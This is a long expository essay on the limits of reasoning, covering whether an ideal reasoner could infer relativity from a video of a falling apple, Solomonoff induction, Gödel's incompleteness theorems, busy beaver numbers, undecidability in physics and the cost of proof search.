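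Even this is too generous, because it assumes that the reasoner knows exactly what acceleration Newton's theory predicts. Calculating that requires the Earth's mass and radius, which are not in the video, so the reasoner has to measure $g$ from the fall itself. If relativity makes the apple accelerate 7 parts in 10 billion faster, the measured $g$ is larger by the same fraction, and Newton's theory with this $g$ fits just as well. The correction therefore provides no evidence for relativity, even with more videos of the same fall.

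Relativity also makes the motion depend slightly on the apple's speed. Adjusting $g$ does not hide this effect, but it is only of order $v^2/c^2$. The apple is moving at about 65 centimetres a second by the third frame, so the effect shifts it by roughly $10^{-19}$ metres, less than a ten-thousandth of the width of a proton. Astronomers found a measurable difference in Mercury's orbit, which turns 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts (titotal gives 38).

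### Shadows, colours and grass

Defenders of the claim reply that the fall is the least informative thing in the video. Shadows show where the light comes from, shading shows the apple's shape, and drops of water on its skin bend light. A commenter on *That Alien Message* listed what one might learn from a video of a falling rock, including the density of the air, the rock's chemical composition and the structure of the camera. Another commenter, an undergraduate, sketched a much longer route in which the reasoner guesses the symmetries behind special relativity (Einstein's earlier theory of space and time), uses them to help derive electromagnetism, and eventually arrives at quantum theory and general relativity.

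This route is a plausible way to come up with the theory. General relativity extends special relativity from flat to curved spacetime, and someone who had reached the flat version would probably try the curved one. But many of the steps are guesses, and the video lacks much of the information that could check them. The light from any point has a spectrum, an intensity at each wavelength. Recording it from 400 to 700 nanometres in steps of one nanometre would take about 300 numbers, but a webcam records only three, for red, green and blue. Countless different spectra produce the same three numbers. One reply to the list noted that this removes the information that would identify the rock's chemistry. A water drop or a lens flare can spread the colours over neighbouring pixels and preserve a little of that information, but probably too little to detect above the noise of an ordinary camera.

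The blade of grass has a similar problem. How far it bends under its own weight depends on

$$\frac{\rho A g L^3}{EI},$$

where $\rho$ is its density, $A$ the area of its cross-section, $L$ its length and $EI$ its stiffness. Doubling both gravity and the stiffness leaves the picture exactly the same. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* gives a plainer example of missing information: if someone has three siblings, a brother, a sister and one whose sex nobody mentions, no superintelligence can work out the third.

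Some defenders argue that the apple's existence is itself evidence, because apples need chemistry, chemistry needs quantum mechanics, and few sets of simple laws could produce an apple. But titotal showed readers pictures of an apple and a field of grass, invited them to find a route to relativity, and then revealed that both were computer graphics, made with programs that contain neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. A picture of an apple may therefore come from a world, or a program, with different laws. A real recording might still be more informative, since a camera could pick up details that the artist's software left out.

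### Solomonoff induction

Yudkowsky measures people against *Solomonoff induction*, a mathematical version of the ideal reasoner that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. Its hypotheses are computer programs that print out observations. Before any data arrive, a program $\ell$ bits long gets a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, the probability of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. As data come in, the reasoner discards every program whose output doesn't match. The weight behind an observed string of bits $x$ is then

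$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x}2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where $U$ is the computer that runs each program $p$. To predict the next bit, the reasoner compares the weight of the surviving programs that print a 0 next with the weight of those that print a 1. This is Ockham's razor with numbers, since every extra bit of length halves a hypothesis's prior probability.

Defenders argue that the video contains more than enough data. They guess that general relativity and quantum theory would each fit in less than a kilobyte of code, or 8,000 bits. An uncompressed colour frame of two million pixels holds about 50 million bits. If each bit can eliminate half of the remaining probability, a single frame seems to hold thousands of times more bits than the reasoner needs.

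But a file's size is a poor measure of the evidence in it. Most of those bits either record random noise or repeat what neighbouring pixels already show. As titotal puts it, a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with the lens cap on is hardly better than a Game Boy camera. Bits favour relativity only if they are more probable under it than under its rivals, and a video of a falling apple contains practically no such bits.

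The laws are also only part of the program, which must describe the apple, the light and the camera as well to print the right pixels. A program that draws an apple and moves it down by $\tfrac12gt^2$ needs neither curved spacetime nor an Earth. If adding relativity makes the shortest such program 1,000 bits longer, the prior odds against the longer program are $2^{1000}$ to 1, or about $10^{301}$ to 1, and a likelihood ratio close to 1 barely changes those odds.

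Defenders doubt that the penalty is so large. Einstein's equations are hard to solve on a computer, but someone fluent in curved geometry can write them in a few symbols. A reader of Understanding AI's review of the 2025 book similarly argued that a superintelligence would have differential geometry among its many tools. This may narrow the gap in complexity between Einstein's theory and Newton's, but constant acceleration is still simpler than either.

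A better reply is that a real image is full of detail, so a program that draws each leaf separately would be long. A program that runs simple laws forward from the Big Bang and then specifies where to look might be shorter. Picking out one cubic metre and one second in the history of the observable universe takes only about 330 bits. However, the program would also have to specify the chance events that led to this particular apple, and nobody knows how long that would make it. So we don't know which laws an ideal reasoner would favour if it used every pixel.

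### Objections to using it as the standard

A one-kilobyte program is one of $2^{8000}$ possible files. The video rules out nearly all of them, but not the programs that print the same frames and differ only in what happens later or off screen. The relative weights of those programs remain the same as in the prior.

Those weights depend on the programming language. A program written in one language will run in another if one adds an interpreter, so the shortest programs for $x$ in languages $A$ and $B$ have lengths that satisfy

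$$|K_A(x)-K_B(x)|\le c,$$

where $c$ depends on the two languages but not on $x$. With enough informative data the constant stops mattering, but with three frames it can decide the ranking. A language with a built-in command for the curvature of spacetime makes relativity cheap, and one designed for video games makes constant acceleration cheap. If the interpreter takes 10,000 bits, it is longer than the defenders' whole estimate for general relativity.

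Solomonoff induction is also uncomputable. Its exact weights depend on whether each program will eventually print the next bit or run forever without doing so, and no algorithm can determine this for every program. The weights can be approximated by limiting the programs' length and running time, but trying them all soon becomes infeasible. There are about $2\times10^{90}$ programs of 300 bits (under 40 bytes), and only about $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe. Any real reasoner must find promising theories in some other way, and the formula does not provide one.

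An early commenter on *That Alien Message* proposed giving a limited version of the method three frames of a ball to see whether it would produce anything like modern physics. Yudkowsky replied that if anyone had an AI capable of this, either they had already made it safe or humanity was doomed. The commenter answered, reasonably, that a limited version would not be a full AI.

The closest test was a 2022 LessWrong contest in which the organiser posted a binary message and asked readers to find the program that produced it. He gave them two weeks, and according to *alien message contest solution* they needed two days. People can evidently recover a short program from its raw output, at least when someone has chosen the program as a puzzle and stored its output in a standard computer format, but neither condition holds for webcam footage of an apple.

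### Listing, ranking and relying on a theory

People in this dispute conflate three achievements. A reasoner *lists* a theory if it is among the candidates they consider, and *ranks it first* if they find it more probable than each rival. To be justified in *relying* on it, they need enough evidence to act on its predictions where the rivals predict something else.

Yudkowsky claimed only that the superintelligence would list general relativity as a hypothesis. For an ideal reasoner this is true but trivial, because Solomonoff induction includes every computable theory before it sees any of the video.

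Listing general relativity as a hypothesis would be a feat for a real mind, but the video might help by prompting the right idea. One of titotal's rival explanations is that the apple is in an accelerating spaceship. If nothing in the frames distinguishes this from an apple falling under gravity, perhaps gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing, which is the idea Einstein built general relativity on. A brilliant reasoner who already knew the mathematics of curved spaces could plausibly get from there to a candidate theory. Yudkowsky's sentence is therefore defensible as he wrote it, but the theory would come mostly from the mathematics the reasoner already knew.

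Most of titotal's arguments concern ranking and relying, and for the fall itself they succeed.

| Theory | Can the reasoner list it? | Does the video rank it first? | Can the reasoner rely on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples here fall with constant acceleration | Yes | Yes, after a few more frames | Yes, for similar apples near the camera |
| All masses attract each other by an inverse-square law | Yes | No, simpler explanations fit | No |
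| General relativity | Perhaps, with enough mathematics | Not from the fall; unknown for an ideal reasoner using every pixel | No |

Listing a theory as a possibility is still useful to someone who can act. Navigation satellites' clocks gain 38 microseconds a day, in which time light travels about 11 kilometres, so engineers who relied on the wrong theory would soon be giving people positions that were kilometres off. They couldn't learn from the apple video whether to correct the clocks. But Yudkowsky and Soares point out on If Anyone Builds It that a civilisation unsure of a theory can often prepare for both possibilities. Engineers who had only listed relativity could launch a clock with an adjustable rate, compare it with one on the ground for a day, and set it accordingly.

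## Checking whether Gödel's theorems block a mathematical problem

Mathematicians work from axioms instead of measurements, but axioms, like data, can be insufficient to answer a question. In 1931 the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel proved that nearly every formal system mathematicians use has statements that its axioms can neither prove nor disprove. People often cite his result as a reason that some famous problem, or even a final theory of physics, may be beyond any intellect. For most problems, one can check whether his result applies.

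### The two incompleteness theorems

A formal system is *consistent* if no statement can be both proved and disproved in it, and *complete* if every statement in its language can be proved or disproved in it. In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser strengthened Gödel's *first incompleteness theorem* by proving that a system is incomplete if it is consistent, contains a modest amount of arithmetic, and has axioms that a machine could list. By the *second incompleteness theorem*, which needs slightly more arithmetic, such a system contains no proof of its own consistency.

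Adding axioms to a system that meets Gödel's conditions does not make it complete, as long as the system remains consistent and a machine can still list its axioms. In this it differs from a sudoku with too few digits, which becomes solvable once the printer supplies the missing ones.

All three conditions matter. An inconsistent system is complete but worthless, because every statement follows from a contradiction. Without the condition about listing, one could take every true statement about whole numbers as an axiom, but nobody would know what the axioms were. The system must also cover both addition and multiplication of whole numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* lists several systems to which the theorems don't apply, including the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition alone, the basic algebra of the real numbers, and elementary Euclidean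 geometry. All are complete, and a computer can in principle answer any question in them.

### From the halting problem to Gödel

The shortest route to the first theorem goes through computer programs. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually halt or run forever. The proof takes three steps:

1. Suppose that such a program exists, and call it $P$.
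2. Use $P$ to write another program, $D$. Given the code of any program $Q$, $D$ finds out whether $Q$ halts when it runs on its own code, and then does the opposite. If $Q$ halts, $D$ runs forever, and if $Q$ runs forever, $D$ halts.
3. Run $D$ on its own code. It halts if it runs forever and runs forever if it halts, which is impossible, so $P$ cannot exist.

In *PHYS771 Lecture 3*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson derives Gödel's first incompleteness theorem from the unsolvability of the halting problem. Suppose that a formal system $F$ is complete and proves only true statements. To learn whether a program halts, one could go through all the proofs in $F$, shortest first, until one proved either that the program halts or that it never halts. Completeness guarantees that such a proof exists. This search would solve the halting problem, so no such $F$ exists.

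This argument assumes that the theorems of $F$ are true, which is a stronger assumption than consistency. A commenter under Aaronson's post *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines* removed the assumption with a program $R$ that searches $F$ for proofs about its own behaviour. $R$ halts if it finds a proof that it never halts, and enters an endless loop if it finds a proof that it halts. If $F$ contained either proof, $R$ would find it and do the opposite, and a record of its steps would be a proof in $F$ of the opposite conclusion, so $F$ would be inconsistent. So if $F$ is consistent, it contains neither proof and $R$ searches forever, which makes the statement "$R$ never halts" true but unprovable in $F$.

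The second theorem follows quickly. One can write out the argument just given within $F$, as a proof that if $F$ is consistent, $R$ never halts. If $F$ also contained a proof of its own consistency, combining the two would prove in $F$ that $R$ never halts, and no such proof exists.

### What the theorems leave open

Any statement without a proof in one system has a proof in another, if only in the system that takes it as an axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore calls it a common misunderstanding that Gödel found a truth nobody can prove. A more useful example is the consistency of *Peano Arithmetic* (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Nobody can prove in PA that PA is consistent, but the proof is easy in ZFC, the standard axioms for set theory. Proving ZFC consistent requires a stronger system, and so on without end, so mathematicians always have to trust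 a system whose consistency they could prove only from still stronger assumptions.

Gödel's theorems do not give people an advantage over machines. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that they do, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument at length. Lucas said that for any consistent machine that can do arithmetic, there is a statement that the machine cannot prove but that we can see is true. He concluded that a mind is not a machine.

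There is now wide agreement that Lucas's argument fails. The standard reply, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1960, is that we can see only that $R$ never halts *if* $F$ is consistent, and $F$ can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that $R$ never halts, we would need to know that $F$ is consistent, and people often can't tell whether a system is consistent. In 1932 the logician Alonzo Church suggested to Gödel that the incompleteness results would not apply to a system Church had devised. Two of Church's colleagues later proved that the system was inconsistent.

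In a 1951 lecture, Gödel said that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems about whole numbers that people can never solve. He believed the first, but for philosophical reasons, and accepted that his theorems are compatible with both. In any case, a person and an AI that reason from the same fixed axioms face the same unprovable statements, however intelligent either is.

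### How to check a particular problem

The first step is to check whether a finite search would settle the problem. If it would, Gödel's theorems can't block the problem, because a record of the complete search would be a proof. For example, a finite search would settle whether White can always force a win at chess, although it may need far more computing time than is available.

A problem that can be stated entirely in the language of elementary geometry or real-number algebra belongs to one of the complete systems, so it cannot be independent, whereas a problem about whole numbers or infinite sets might be.

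For these problems, one should find out whether anyone has proved independence, since independence needs its own proof. Logicians have two main methods. They can show that adding either the statement or its negation to the system would not introduce a contradiction. Or they can show that the statement implies the system's consistency, in which case the second incompleteness theorem implies that the system, if consistent, cannot prove the statement. A long history of failed attempts to solve a problem is a poor substitute for such a proof. Fermat's Last Theorem went unproved for more than 350 years before Andrew Wiles completed a proof in the 1990s.

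If somebody has proved a problem independent, it still matters which axiom system it is independent of. Many of the well-known examples are independent only of Peano arithmetic (PA), and mathematicians routinely use much stronger axioms.

### Problems that one counterexample would settle

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is false, some even number greater than 2 is not such a sum, and checking all the smaller primes would prove this. That calculation can be carried out in Peano arithmetic (PA), so PA would disprove the conjecture. Therefore, if the conjecture is independent of PA, it has no counterexample and is true.

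The same holds for the Riemann hypothesis, for which an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof in November 2026. The usual formulation concerns the zeros of a function of complex numbers, but the hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that for every whole number $n>1$,

$$\sigma(n)<H_n+e^{H_n}\ln H_n,$$

where $\sigma(n)$ is the sum of the numbers that divide $n$, and $H_n=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n$. For $n=12$ the two sides are 28 and about 28.3. One number that broke the inequality would refute the hypothesis, and anyone could check it with enough arithmetic.

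Nobody could therefore prove Goldbach's conjecture independent of PA and leave its truth open, because proving independence would also prove the conjecture, in whatever stronger system was used. The argument does not cover every question about whole numbers. The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. If it were false, there would be a largest pair, but no finite calculation could confirm that no larger pair exists.

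### Three independent statements compared

Goodstein's theorem is about sequences of whole numbers. Each sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. The next term comes from changing every 2 to a 3 and subtracting 1, the one after that from changing every 3 to a 4 and subtracting 1, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83 and keeps rising for an extremely long time. It eventually returns to 0, after a number of steps that has about 121 million digits.

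Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence ends at 0. His proof replaces the base in each term with an infinite number. Changing the base from 3 to 4 then makes no difference, and subtracting 1 makes the infinite number smaller. Infinite numbers of this kind, called *ordinals*, cannot go on decreasing forever. In 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that the theorem has no proof in PA, which is too weak to justify this use of ordinals. PA contains a proof for any particular starting number, since one can in principle write out the whole sequence, but it contains no single proof that covers every starting number.

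The *Paris–Harrington theorem* (1977) is similar. Any six people at a party include three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. Ramsey's theorem extends this to larger groups and more kinds of relationship, and its finite version has a proof in PA. Paris and Leo Harrington numbered the guests and also required the group to have at least as many members as its lowest number. A large enough party still contains such a group, but the general statement has no proof in PA.

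Mathematicians regard both theorems as settled because both have proofs in ZFC. But ZFC, if it is consistent, can neither prove nor disprove the *continuum hypothesis*, the claim that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Aaronson recounts how Gödel showed in 1939 that adding the hypothesis to the axioms of set theory creates no new contradiction, and how Paul Cohen showed the same for its negation in 1963. No calculation could turn up a counterexample, so we cannot infer from the hypothesis's independence whether it is true.

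| Statement | Independent of | Has a proof in | Do mathematicians think it is true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodstein's theorem | PA | ZFC | Yes |
| Paris–Harrington theorem | PA | ZFC | Yes |
| Every "projective" set of real numbers has a well-defined length | ZFC | ZFC with certain very large infinite sets | Many set theorists do |
| Continuum hypothesis | ZFC | No widely accepted system | They disagree |

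The projective sets in the third row are the sets you can build from simple sets by certain standard operations. Mathematicians did not know for decades whether every projective set has a well-defined length (technically, is measurable).

### Busy beaver numbers as a scale

Goodstein's theorem is a statement that PA cannot prove. The *busy beaver numbers* give a way to look for a similar limit in ZFC. A *Turing machine* is an imaginary computer that moves along an endless tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time, and its size is the number of internal states it can be in. The busy beaver number BB($n$) is the largest number of steps taken by any $n$-state machine with two symbols that starts from a blank tape and eventually halts.

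*At the Limits of Computability* (2026) explains that proving BB($n$) = $B$ requires finding an $n$-state machine that halts after exactly $B$ steps and proving that every other $n$-state machine either halts within $B$ steps or never halts. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. A year later, the computer scientist Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove this was the maximum.

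An online group, mostly amateurs without academic posts, proved in 2024 that the fifth Busy Beaver value is 47,176,870. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how the proof reduces nearly 17 trillion five-state machines to 181,385,789 essentially different ones and determines whether each one halts. General methods dealt with all but 13, which needed individual proofs. One of those 13 runs for more than $5\times10^{51}$ steps before it falls into a repeating pattern. Coq, a proof assistant like Lean, checked the whole proof. According to bbchallenge's *BB(5) = 47,176,870*, the check takes about ten hours on an ordinary laptop. The existing axioms were always sufficient to settle the value, but doing so required new methods and a great deal of organised work.

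Larger machines can encode famous problems. A 25-state machine looks for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and halts if it finds one, and a 744-state machine does the same for the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone who knew BB(25) could in principle run the Goldbach machine for that many steps. If it had not halted by then, it never would, and the conjecture would be true.

One can also build a machine that goes through every proof in ZFC and halts if it finds a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, this machine never halts, but by the second incompleteness theorem nobody can prove that in ZFC. Nobody can prove the busy beaver number for a machine of that size in ZFC either, since one could use the value to determine whether the machine halts. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) gave the first explicit machine of roughly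 this kind, with 7,910 states. By August 2025 the record was down to 432. Four people reduced it to 335, 254, 230 and then 215 states in ten days of October 2026, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*. Two of them used ChatGPT to find their machines, and the last three machines have computer-checked proofs that people wrote with AI help.

The instructions for a 215-state machine fit in about half a kilobyte. ZFC first fails to determine the value of BB(n) somewhere between BB(6), the first value that nobody has proved, and BB(215). In *The Busy Beaver Frontier*, Aaronson conjectured that it already fails at 20 states. In 2025, after others had found that BB(6) is far larger than previously shown, he wondered in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* whether the threshold might be as low as about seven states.

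Some questions about machines with only six states already look very hard. One machine, whose halting was an open question in 2025, starts with the number 8 and repeatedly adds half of the current number, rounded down, giving 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. It halts if the odd numbers in the sequence ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. If odd and even numbers turn up like heads and tails, the machine will almost certainly never halt, but nobody knew how to prove that. A proof could need a new axiom or just a new idea. Ideas are still producing results, since BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) reports a clear rise in the number of six-state machines solved that September, largely through AI solvers.

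### Choosing new axioms

When a statement is independent of ZFC, mathematicians can look for another axiom that settles it. The most studied candidates are *large cardinal axioms*, which assert that there are infinite sets so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. Some imply that ZFC is consistent, and stronger ones settle the question about projective sets.

An axiom has no proof, so mathematicians need another reason to accept it. In a 1947 essay on the continuum problem, Gödel distinguished two kinds of reason. An axiom may follow naturally from what we mean by a set, or it may be so useful in solving old problems and shortening known proofs that mathematicians should accept it the way physicists accept a well-tested theory.

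Donald Martin's work on infinite games is a good example of such a test. In these games, two players take turns choosing whole numbers. In 1970 Martin used a large cardinal axiom to prove that one player must have a winning strategy in every game of a broad class. In 1975 he proved this for an important part of that class, the Borel games, using ZFC alone. If the large cardinal axiom had implied something false about the Borel games, the later work could have exposed it.

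The philosopher Peter Koellner considers the evidence for some new axioms strong. His main example is an axiom about infinite games that settles the standard questions about projective sets. Several other axioms, proposed for quite different reasons, all imply it, much as separate experiments can support one physical theory. The logician Solomon Feferman was sceptical. He argued that the mathematics used in science needs far less than ZFC, and he came to think that the continuum hypothesis is too vague to have a definite answer. Azriel Lévy and Robert Solovay showed in the 1960s that the usual large cardinal axioms leave the continuum hypothesis undecided.

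A better reasoner could propose axioms, derive their consequences and look for contradictions more effectively. In the late 1960s William Reinhardt proposed a very strong axiom that Kenneth Kunen refuted in 1971, and a faster reasoner might have found the refutation in an afternoon. But if an axiom is consistent, even a perfect search for contradictions never ends. The reasoner would become more confident that the axiom is consistent without proving it, and would still have to decide how much the axiom's fruitful consequences count in its favour.

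If Feferman was right, the continuum hypothesis may have no answer for greater intelligence to find. But the logician Rachael Alvir, interviewed in Wolchover's *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?*, expects that new techniques could still settle it, perhaps through a new axiom, an infinite scheme of axioms or a different logic. She thinks the failure to decide the question so far is very little evidence that nobody can.

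### How often ordinary problems are independent

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin has argued that incompleteness is common, and that mathematicians should be more willing to adopt well-supported conjectures as axioms. His argument rests partly on a theorem he proved about the complexity of a string of digits, which is the length of the shortest program that prints it. For any system that meets Gödel's conditions, there is a number $L$ such that nobody can prove, in that system, that any particular string has complexity greater than $L$. Yet almost all long strings have complexity greater than $L$. If someone tosses a coin $L+100$ times and writes down the results, the chance that a program of $L$ bits or fewer could print them is less than 1 in $2^{99}$.

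Chaitin's theorem gives infinitely many statements that are almost certainly true but have no proof. They are all about complexity, however, and the philosopher Torkel Franzén objected that nothing in the theorem suggests that the problems number theorists work on are independent.

Harvey Friedman has spent decades looking for independent statements that resemble ordinary mathematics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two of his results. He showed that proving Kruskal's theorem, a statement about finite branching diagrams, takes axioms much stronger than PA. He also showed that proving a statement about simply defined sets of real numbers takes nearly the full strength of ZFC. Feferman questioned how natural even the best such examples are.

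Independence from ZFC is common in work on arbitrary infinite sets, and it has turned up there in problems that people posed for their own sake, such as Whitehead's problem about infinite groups. For whole numbers, the known examples at the level of ZFC come from logicians who set out to build them. Someone facing an unsolved problem in number theory therefore has much more reason to suspect a missing idea than a missing axiom. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because if Goldbach's conjecture were independent of ZFC, the only way to find out would be to prove the conjecture from stronger axioms, which few number theorists try to do.

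### Undecidability in physics

Undecidable questions also arise in physics. A material has a *spectral gap* if the difference between its two lowest energies stays above some fixed positive amount however large the sample becomes. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved that no algorithm can decide, from a description of how neighbouring particles interact, whether a material has a gap. They designed interactions on a grid that make the lowest-energy state encode the run of a Turing machine, so that whether there is a gap depends on whether the machine halts. If the machine searches for contradictions in ZFC, nobody can prove in ZFC whether the material has a gap.

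This result is about infinitely large grids with interactions that the researchers designed for the proof. Laboratory samples are finite, and one can in principle calculate their energies to any accuracy. The undecidability comes from the halting problem, which the proof encodes. The physicist Claus Kiefer, another of Wolchover's interviewees, mistakenly traces it to the continuum hypothesis and takes it as a reason to think that space and time are discrete, but the particles already sit on a discrete grid. Adding the continuum hypothesis to ZFC would not let us prove any new statements about whether programs halt, so it could not settle the question.

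The physicist Freeman Dyson argued that the laws of physics include the rules for doing mathematics, so physics must be as inexhaustible as mathematics. He welcomed this, and *Goedel and Physics* says he saw incompleteness as an insurance policy against the end of science. In 2002, Stephen Hawking noted that physicists and their theories are part of the universe they describe, much as Gödel's unprovable statement refers to itself, and he came to doubt that a finite set of principles could be an ultimate theory. *Physics as the science of the possible* (2021) examines how valid this reasoning is.

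*Gödel's incompleteness theorem and universal physics theories* (2019) reports the objection that physics relies on geometry, which Gödel's theorems may not apply to. This is not enough, because physical systems include computers, and any theory that describes computers can express the halting problem. A stronger objection is that a set of laws can be complete without answering every question about what follows from them. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that John Conway invented in 1970, a few short rules determine what every cell does next. People have built working computers out of its patterns, so no algorithm can tell in every case whether a pattern will eventually die out, even though the rules are complete.

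Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, take the argument furthest. They assume that a theory of quantum gravity would be a formal system with finitely many axioms, from which one calculates space and time. By Gödel's theorem, there would be true statements in its language that the theory could not prove. They suggest that these include facts about the microstates of black holes, the detailed arrangements underlying what we see from outside. To certify these truths, they propose adding a "truth predicate", a set of axioms that no machine could list. They conclude that a purely algorithmic theory of everything is impossible and that the universe cannot be a computer simulation.

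The objection about laws and consequences applies here too. Gödel's theorem guarantees that some statement has no proof, but not that the statement concerns black holes. On the standard account, a black hole of a given size has a finite, though enormous, number of microstates, and a computer can in principle produce any finite list. Faizal and colleagues also misstate Chaitin's theorem as the claim that every sufficiently complex statement is undecidable. A counterexample is the statement $r=r$, where $r$ is a random number with a billion digits. This statement is as complex as $r$, but its proof takes one line.

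The truth predicate would not help a physicist, since no one could work out what its axioms are. Faizal and colleagues appeal to Lucas and Penrose to explain how people might reach such truths, but most philosophers reject the Lucas-Penrose argument. Their conclusion about simulation does not follow, because a computer only has to apply a world's laws one step at a time to simulate that world. For example, any laptop can run the Game of Life, although no computer can predict what will eventually happen to every pattern in it.

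## Estimating the cost of finding a proof

For most open problems, incompleteness is a smaller worry than the work needed to find a proof. Even if the axioms settle the question, the proof may be too long to write down, or short enough to read but still too hard to find.

### Checking a proof and searching for one

Suppose a game starts with the number 1, and each move either doubles the current number or subtracts 3 from it. A player can reach 11 by the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 7, 14, 11. The starting number is like an axiom, the two moves are like rules of proof, and the sequence is like a proof that 11 can be reached. Checking the sequence takes eight simple calculations, but finding it by trying every sequence of moves, shortest first, takes up to 510 attempts. If the shortest route had 40 moves, checking it would take 40 calculations, but finding it could take about two trillion attempts.

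A player who searched for a route to 12 in this way would never stop. A better player would notice that neither move can turn a number that isn't a multiple of 3 into one that is. Since the game starts at 1, the player can never reach 12 or any other multiple of 3.

A search that considers $b$ moves at each of $n$ steps covers about $b^n$ sequences, while the time needed to check a proof grows roughly in proportion to its length. The table assumes a computer that tries a billion sequences a second. A *lemma* is a result that one proves first and then uses in the main proof.

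| Moves considered at each step | Steps in the proof | Sequences to try | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | $10^{20}$ | 3,200 years |
| 3 | 20 | 3.5 billion | 3.5 seconds |
| 3 | 60 | $4\times10^{28}$ | 1.3 trillion years |
| 3, with the right lemma halfway | 60 | $4\times10^{14}$ | 5 days |

Extra speed helps little. With ten possible moves at each step, a computer that runs a million times faster can find proofs only six steps longer in the same time. Judgement helps more, because ruling out seven of every ten moves roughly doubles the length of proof that a reasoner can find in that time. The lemma helps most, because it replaces one search of $3^{60}$ sequences with two of $3^{30}$. Someone has to think of the lemma, but even testing a million candidates at five days each would take only about 13,000 years.

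Working forward from the axioms without a goal is worse still. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, give a deliberately silly example that starts with $k$ statements and, in each round, joins every pair from the previous round with "and". The number of statements grows roughly as $k, k^2, k^4, k^8, \ldots$ With ten axioms, the fourth round produces about $10^{16}$ statements and the fifth $10^{32}$, all of them true and worthless. If a computer took a day to finish the fourth round, one a trillion times faster couldn't finish the fifth in a day.

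### Gödel's letter to von Neumann

In March 1956 Gödel wrote to John von Neumann, a mathematician and pioneer of computing who was ill with cancer. Gödel (1956), in *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*, imagined a machine that takes a statement $F$ and a number $n$ and determines whether $F$ has a proof $n$ symbols long. Let $\Psi(F,n)$ be the number of steps the machine needs. The worst case for each length is

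$$\varphi(n)=\max_F \Psi(F,n),$$

and Gödel asked how fast $\varphi(n)$ grows for the best possible machine. Trying every string of symbols makes it grow exponentially. He said that it must grow at least as fast as $kn$, for some constant $k$.

If it grew only as fast as $kn$ or $kn^2$, he wrote, machines could entirely replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions, apart from setting up the axioms. One would choose $n$ so large that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking further about the problem. With growth of $kn^2$ and $k$ equal to 1,000, searching for a proof of a million symbols would take $10^{15}$ steps, or about 12 days at a billion steps a second.

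Gödel thought this was quite possible. He knew of no argument for faster growth, and for some other problems mathematicians had already found methods that replace $N$ trials with about $\log N$ steps. He wondered whether the same was true of testing whether a number is prime. Trial division of a 100-digit number takes up to $10^{50}$ divisions. Mathematicians have since found methods whose number of steps grows only as a fixed power of the number of digits, so his optimism about that problem was justified.

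The search is finite because length is measured in symbols. A limit on the number of lines would not make it finite, since a single line can be as long as one likes. *The undecidability of k-provability* (Buss, 1991) showed that for one standard proof system, no algorithm can decide whether a statement has a proof of at most $k$ lines.

### What P versus NP would mean for reasoning

The letter came to light only around 1989. Urquhart, in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory*, writes that one can see Gödel's question as the first formulation of the *P versus NP* problem. *P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. *NP* is the class of those for which a computer can check a "yes" that quickly, given the right evidence, such as a proof. Nobody has proved that the two classes are the same or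 that they differ.

A problem in NP is *NP-complete* if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. In *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II*, Buss (1995) proved that deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most $n$ symbols is NP-complete. This is true even in propositional logic, which only combines statements using "and", "or" and "not". He also proved Gödel's claim that the time needed to decide this grows at least in proportion to $n$.

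If P equals NP and the fast method is practical, most of what intelligence can add to proof search would come from finding that method. Afterwards, mathematicians of very different ability would find the same proofs if they used the same program. Better reasoning would still help in choosing axioms and deciding which questions to ask. The program would also find planted cliques and the secret keys of random-number generators, since both are problems in NP. But the method might not be practical. If the number of steps grew as $n^{10}$, where $n$ is the length of the proof in symbols, finding a proof of 1,000 symbols would take $10^{30}$ steps, or about 32 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

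If P does not equal NP, as most computer scientists expect, any reasoner, however intelligent, will take too long to prove some statements that have proofs of reasonable length. But this does not establish which statements these are, or whether anyone wants to prove them. Returns to intelligence could also stay high for longer than if P equalled NP, because there would be no single fast method that made further cleverness useless.

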